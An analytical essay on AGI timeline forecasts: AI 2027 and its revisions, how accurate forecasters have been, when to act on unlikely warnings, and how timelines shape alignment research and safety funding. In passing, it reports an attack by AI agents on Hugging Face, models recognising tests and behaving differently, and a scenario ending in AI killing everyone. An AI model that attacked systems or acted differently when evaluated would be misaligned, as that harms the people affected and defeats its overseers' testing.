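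Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a more reassuring conclusion about tornado alerts in the south-eastern United States. In their survey of 4,162 residents, a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they took shelter, and people generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Simmons and Sutter's earlier study deserves more weight because it counted deaths and injuries, while the survey relied on what people said about their own behaviour. Even in the earlier study, the effect was much smaller than a complete loss of trust.

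Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to AGI forecasts. A tornado warning comes from one agency, covers a small area and proves right or wrong within about an hour, so residents can learn from experience how much to trust the warnings. AGI forecasts come from dozens of people who define AGI differently, and they take years to settle. Listeners can't work out a false-alarm rate, so they may judge all the forecasters by one memorable mistake.

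On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the conservative website Townhall published *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), which used Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists to argue against "AI doomerism". Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do the job better. The failure of a forecast about one profession is little evidence of whether people can control a superintelligence, but it gave readers an easy reason to dismiss Hinton's other warnings.

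### What *AI 2027* forecast

*AI 2027* is a roughly month-by-month story about how AI might develop. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit run by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, summarises the plot. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. They pass the human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. In one of the two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

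AI 2027 was named after the year its authors considered the most likely for AGI to arrive, though they put the chance of it arriving that year below 50%. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, meaning that he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by then, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

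AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives both men's median AGI forecasts over the years. They set a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the medians about a year and a half earlier, and the last row of the table applies that change.

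| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that this put AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast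 had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance, so they had badly underestimated the pace of progress, while their critics had complained that they overestimated it.

### What critics and officials made of the revisions

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Two months before its publication, he had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes this view as common among Trump officials at the time. His reading it doesn't seem to have changed the administration's policy that year, since President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December.

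In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. Gary Marcus replied in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around an idea that was never grounded in sound analysis. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who had said in August that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproved, was angry at having been misled. Marcus had a point about the scenario's title, and he had called the scenario a work of fiction when it first appeared. But he named no policy that depended on it, and Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast by only about two years.

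Newspapers made the change look bigger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors' new date for superintelligence was 2034, which looks like a six-year delay from the scenario's early 2028. The AI Futures Project complained that such reports compared the old most likely year with a new median, and attributed results to Kokotajlo that came from a model using Lifland's assumptions. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

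"AI 2027" was partly responsible for the confusion. The text stressed several times that the forecast was uncertain, but the title included a year, and Kokotajlo and his coauthors admit that they didn't display their medians prominently. The damage was limited, though. In July 2026 Axios gave advance coverage to their next proposal, to delay superintelligence until 2040, and in September a Republican senator's subcommittee invited Kokotajlo to testify. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer probably did more to restore interest in his warnings than any correction could have.

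### Which side has been more wrong?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

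| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, on Todd's count |
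| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about both tests than most forecasters, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He has some stake in the result, because people had accused him of repeating company hype when he wrote in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Most of his examples also concern AI's performance on tests. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

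AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five forecasts settled by August 2026. Four had missed, all by predicting events too early. Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was one miss, and his 2014 warning of serious danger within ten years was another. The other three settled forecasts were Hinton's on radiologists, Sam Altman's on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's on AI writing 90% of code.

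The two results are compatible because the ledger collects the most publicized predictions, while Todd included large panels of people who made no headlines. A list of bold claims about early dates will mostly contain claims that prove too early. The size of a miss also matters. Kokotajlo told senators in September 2026 that AI was now writing almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei was therefore wrong by months, at least for such companies, while the AI researchers were wrong about mathematics by 28 years.

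*AI 2027* did well by this standard, though the people who wrote it also graded it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a development predicted to take a year would take about 18 months. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. Revenue had grown faster than predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd put Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

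Prominent sceptics have made large mistakes too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which the commentator Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and Alphabet's by 15%, and both grew faster in the first half of 2026. But mistaken claims that AGI is far seem to attract less ridicule than mistaken claims that it is near, perhaps because they seldom include a date that would prompt anyone to check them.

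### When is an unlikely warning worth acting on?

A warning can be worth acting on even if it will probably prove wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. Suppose a government heard that estimate and believed it. It could spend $2 billion on testing models and preparing for emergencies, which would prevent $50 billion of damage if the AI arrived. (These sums are invented.)

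Preparing costs the government $2 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if the AI arrives. At a 6% chance of arrival, preparing prevents $3 billion of damage on average, so it is the better choice, although it will look like a waste of money 94 times out of 100. The break-even chance is the cost divided by the damage prevented, or 4% here.

More drastic policies require warnings that are more likely to be right. If a long halt to AI development cost $40 billion and would prevent $80 billion of damage if the warning were right, it would make sense only if the warning had more than a 50% chance of being right. The same 6% estimate would therefore justify the tests but not the halt.

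Suppose each false alarm does $1.5 billion of harm by making the public less willing to follow the next warning. A 94% chance of that harm adds about $1.4 billion, on average, to the cost of preparing. The total is then about $3.4 billion, more than the $3 billion benefit. Lost trust therefore raises the break-even chance from 4% to nearly 7%. A government could avoid some of this cost by buying things that would be useful anyway, such as better computer security.

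The calculation breaks down for human extinction, because if we treat the loss as almost unlimited, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any expense. The argument then depends on whether the estimate is credible and whether the proposed policy would reduce the danger.

### Why a probability protects credibility better than a year

Someone who names a year will be either right or wrong once it passes, and changing their mind before then looks like a retreat. In his Senate testimony, Kokotajlo instead gave a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, which told listeners that it may well not happen by then. He can move to 40% or 60% as evidence comes in without abandoning his forecast.

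Forecasts stated as probabilities can still be judged wrong. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 50% chance each and none happens, listeners should conclude that the forecaster is overconfident, because if the forecasts were accurate, the chance of that result would be about one in a thousand. Listeners can make this judgment only if each forecast has a deadline and a clear definition of the event.

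Weather research offers some direct support. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a game in which people used a temperature forecast and a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost far more. Slightly reducing false alarms had little effect on how often people followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions. However, the players got feedback after every round, which people who hear AGI forecasts will not get.

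Journalists may report a forecast's year without its probability, as happened with *AI 2027*. Forecasters can make that harder by putting the probability in the title or the first sentence.

A missed date would hurt the credibility of *AI 2027* more now than when it was published. In April 2025 it could truthfully present 2027 as only the most likely year, but its forecast is now that AI will probably be able to replace human researchers before the year ends. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and Anthropic postponed its next training run 20 days after the forecast was published. A warning about AI can delay what it predicts, and if it does, it will look like a false alarm. *AI 2027* could reduce that problem by stating in advance what would count as a slowdown and how many months it should add to the predicted dates.

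## Do short timelines make alignment research better or worse?

Short timelines tend to favour research that gives results quickly, because someone who expects AGI in five years has little reason to start a ten-year project. People who expect AGI soon may also conclude that all research will come too late. MIRI stopped putting technical research first in 2023, partly for that reason. Most alignment researchers instead moved from theory to testing current models, but they might have done so whatever their timelines, because language models gave them something to test.

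### Working against an uncertain deadline

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most research on specific dangers should wait, because the threat was probably decades away and people could not yet see it clearly. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that policy mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

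Ord wanted people to start with work that would stay useful whatever the danger turned out to be, such as setting priorities, training, raising money and recruiting. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grew too fast could lose its values or collapse. He also accepted that some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, but he was unsure how many years ahead it needed to begin.

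In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to do more research straight away. Only people already working can prepare for AI that arrives soon, and extra work helps most where little has been done. He assumed that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. On that assumption, an extra year of research is worth ten times as much on a problem that will get a tenth as much work in total.

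He compared research for AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with research for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"), and asked colleagues to estimate the numbers he needed. Their median answers gave this result:

value of "soon" research ÷ value of "later" research = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The 0.22 means they thought AI was about a fifth as likely to arrive soon as later. They also thought current research would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came soon, and that the problem would eventually get ten times the resources if AI came later. On these estimates, extra research for an early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra research for a later one.

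In a second model, research attracts more research, so the total on each problem grows in proportion to the work already done. The median answers then gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes research for a later arrival about 50% more valuable than research for an earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. His colleagues' answers differed so much that the first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest answer to each question and 153 with the highest.

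Many forecasters now consider AGI within 20 years more likely than not. If the two periods were equally likely and the other answers stayed the same, the models would give 15 and 3, both in favour of preparing for an early arrival. The true figures are probably lower, because far more people are preparing for an early arrival now than in 2015.

### Two projects and three arrival dates

A hypothetical example shows how a timeline affects a grant. Two alignment projects cost the same and start in January 2027. The first takes two years and is worth 10 points, while the second takes ten years and is worth 40. A project is worth nothing if AGI arrives before it finishes. In this example, AGI arrives at the end of 2027, 2032 or 2042, and three funders disagree about how likely each date is.

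| Funder | Chance of 2027 | Chance of 2032 | Chance of 2042 | Value of quick project | Value of slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 25% | 70% | 9.5 | 28 |
| Ben | 10% | 75% | 15% | 9 | 6 |
| Chloe | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2 | 4 |

The quick project finishes in time for 2032 or 2042, so Ana values it at 95% of 10 points, or 9.5. The slow project finishes in time only for 2042, so she values it at 70% of 40 points, or 28.

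Chloe expects AGI soonest, but she should still prefer the slow project. Neither project can finish by the end of 2027, so the chance of AGI that year lowers the value of both without affecting which is better. The slow project is better whenever AGI in 2042 is more than a third as likely as AGI in 2032. A shorter timeline therefore favours quick research only if it makes 2032 more likely relative to 2042, as Ben's does. Google DeepMind was in a similar position to Ben when it chose methods it could use by 2030.

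Ben might still fund both the quick project and the slow one. If a second quick project repeated some of the first one's work and added only 5 points, he would value it at 4.5, less than the slow project's 6.

If Chloe could pay for a campaign that delayed AGI by two years, that would be a better option than either project. The quick project would then certainly finish in time, and its value to her would rise from 2 points to 10.

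The example leaves out some important possibilities. A slow project may publish useful results halfway through, and AI may speed it up. The project may also prepare for the wrong kind of AI. If that cut its value by nine-tenths, as Ord feared for early research, all three funders should choose the quick project.

### MIRI stops putting research first

MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and in January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI would work for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and explain the danger to a wide audience. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median expectation was AGI in nine years, though one person expected it to take 52.

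Short timelines only partly explain the change. In December 2020, Nate Soares had already written that MIRI's main research effort, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". GPT-4 and its predecessor then made some staff more pessimistic about how much time was left. But MIRI also became more hopeful about politics in 2023, and Bourgon attributed much of this to public warnings. He cited statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the extinction statement, and the response to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *TIME*. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

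In one documented case, the 2023 warnings led MIRI, an alignment organisation, to move effort away from alignment research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) presents this shift as a way to help research eventually, because an agreement to "hit the brakes" could give the world time to find a realistic way forward.

A dissenter at MIRI argued in a note to the announcement that the organization was better at research than at public campaigning, and that it should do technical work to support safety standards. One reader predicted that MIRI would fail in politics but succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". A member of MIRI's communications team later wrote, in reply to a forum post by Roko, that some alignment research continued there, "though much less than before", alongside a new technical governance team. But research in the field as a whole grew quickly.

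### From theory to tests of current models

An informal history of AI safety, compiled in 2026, lists 323 events since 2005 and includes counts of preprints. The counts come from keyword searches, and the same preprint can be counted in more than one row.

| Papers posted | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 69 | 125 | 657 |
| Training models on people's preferences | 25 | 275 | 1,777 |
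| AI safety as a whole, counting each paper once | 351 | 890 | 3,813 |

Two older kinds of research, agent foundations and value learning, receded while evaluations grew. Agent foundations, MIRI's speciality, is the mathematical study of how an idealised AI would reason, done before anyone builds one. After 2021 the list has only one event for it, MIRI's change of strategy, and none for value learning, the study of how an AI could work out what people want. Evaluations are tests of models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The history includes no grants specifically for them before 2024, then about $97 million, nearly all in 2024 and 2025. Most of the money came from governments, several of which had set up testing institutes after the Bletchley summit.

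These figures cover only the events the compiler collected, and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. Theory and long-term strategy fell from six of nine events (67%) up to 2013 to about five of 82 (6%) from 2024 onwards. The list is therefore better evidence that other work grew than that theory shrank. Some value learning also continued under another name, since companies now routinely train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.

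Shorter timelines probably encouraged researchers to study current models, but language models also changed what they could study. In 2014 nobody could check whether a chatbot behaved differently when it suspected a test. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark conversations, but in under 1% of real ones. Even a researcher who expected AGI in 2060 would want to understand this behaviour.

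The growth of interpretability research suggests that grant-makers didn't lead the change. The field grew almost tenfold in four years, although the history lists only about $1 million in grants for it. Companies such as Anthropic paid for much of the research themselves, and they had models to study regardless of when they expected AGI.

Researchers doing the new work study a real system, so they are less likely to prepare for the wrong one, an advantage Ord would recognise. But a test can show that today's model deceives people without showing how to prevent a much more capable model from doing so. If prevention requires new theory, a field that mostly runs tests may be late to discover this.

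### Can the field use a surge of money?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argued that funders should probably spend more straight away, partly because AGI might be less than ten years off. It named the FTX Foundation among the donors deciding whether to spend now or later. FTX's collapse then showed that money saved for later can disappear. But spending quickly is useful only if there are enough good projects and people.

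*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, July 2026) models what might happen when the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can turn their shares into grants. In the main scenario, money available for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year. About $20 billion accumulates unused by the end of 2032, and the field can't use the full annual amount until 2033.

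PierreChuzeville describes the model as a scenario, not a forecast, and its estimate of how much funding the field can use already looks low. Manifund expects total funding in 2026 to be twice what the model estimates the field could use well in 2028. Some of the difference arises because the model defines AI safety more strictly, and giving the money away doesn't show that recipients can use it well.

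Some good projects still seem to lack money. In a small competition, Grantmaking.ai, a new scheme under Manifund, received 581 applications and divided $1 million among 33 of them, an average of about $30,000 each. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding those 58 at the same average would have cost less than $2 million. The field can easily afford that, but someone has to read hundreds of applications to find the projects worth funding.

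The Survival and Flourishing Fund had trouble with that work in 2026. Its main round recommended grants totalling more than double the top of its estimate. The number of grants rose by only 31% from 2025, so much of the growth in its giving went into larger grants. The fund's operator had asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals that might do harm. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the operator mistakenly told some of the fund's evaluators that this panel could veto grants. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. He said that problems with the round had delayed decisions, and that some applications the evaluators recommended never received grants.

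Ashkie blamed confusion inside the organisation rather than the amount of money, so this is only weak evidence that the field has too much to spend. SFF also expects to refuse more grants as harmful, and to consult the panel more often, if AI makes the world more chaotic, so urgency could slow some grants down. A recommender in one of its rounds complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process was slow and bad for applicants, but thought the decisions were moderately good.

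Other funders have become much faster. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. On average, it takes five days to decide on grants of up to $20,000, and 12 days to decide on grants of up to $200,000 for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Its average grant is only about $7,000, so it can tolerate some mistakes.

Funders can give larger sums only if there are organisations able to spend them. On 9 September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 for an early idea to $200 million or more for a large expansion. The launch came the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation, but Coefficient must have planned it earlier. Preparing organisations early can help in an emergency, because a group founded afterwards has to hire staff before it can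 respond. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, investigated the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

New organisations also need experienced staff, and a surge of recruits can leave too few experienced people to train them. If 200 experienced researchers can each mentor two newcomers a year and 1,000 people join at once, 600 will have no mentor. Higher salaries won't produce more mentors until some newcomers have gained experience. People without guidance may choose projects that are easy to finish and publish, and funders in a hurry may also prefer those projects.

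Funding could also fall as quickly as it rose. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading labs' value or revenue will fall by about 80% within two years. One commenter said that Claude's estimate was 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher. A crash could hurt donors who own shares in the labs, as well as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who may both have much of their wealth tied to AI.

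Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less after a crash. That could be true of emergency work if the crash delayed AGI, but a delay would make slow research more valuable because more of it could finish in time. In the example, a crash that ruled out AGI in 2027 or 2032 would raise the slow project's value to its full 40 points, just as its funders lost their money. A funder could protect the project by setting aside its full ten-year budget at the start. Redwood's latest grant from Coefficient, worth more than $70 million, covers two years.
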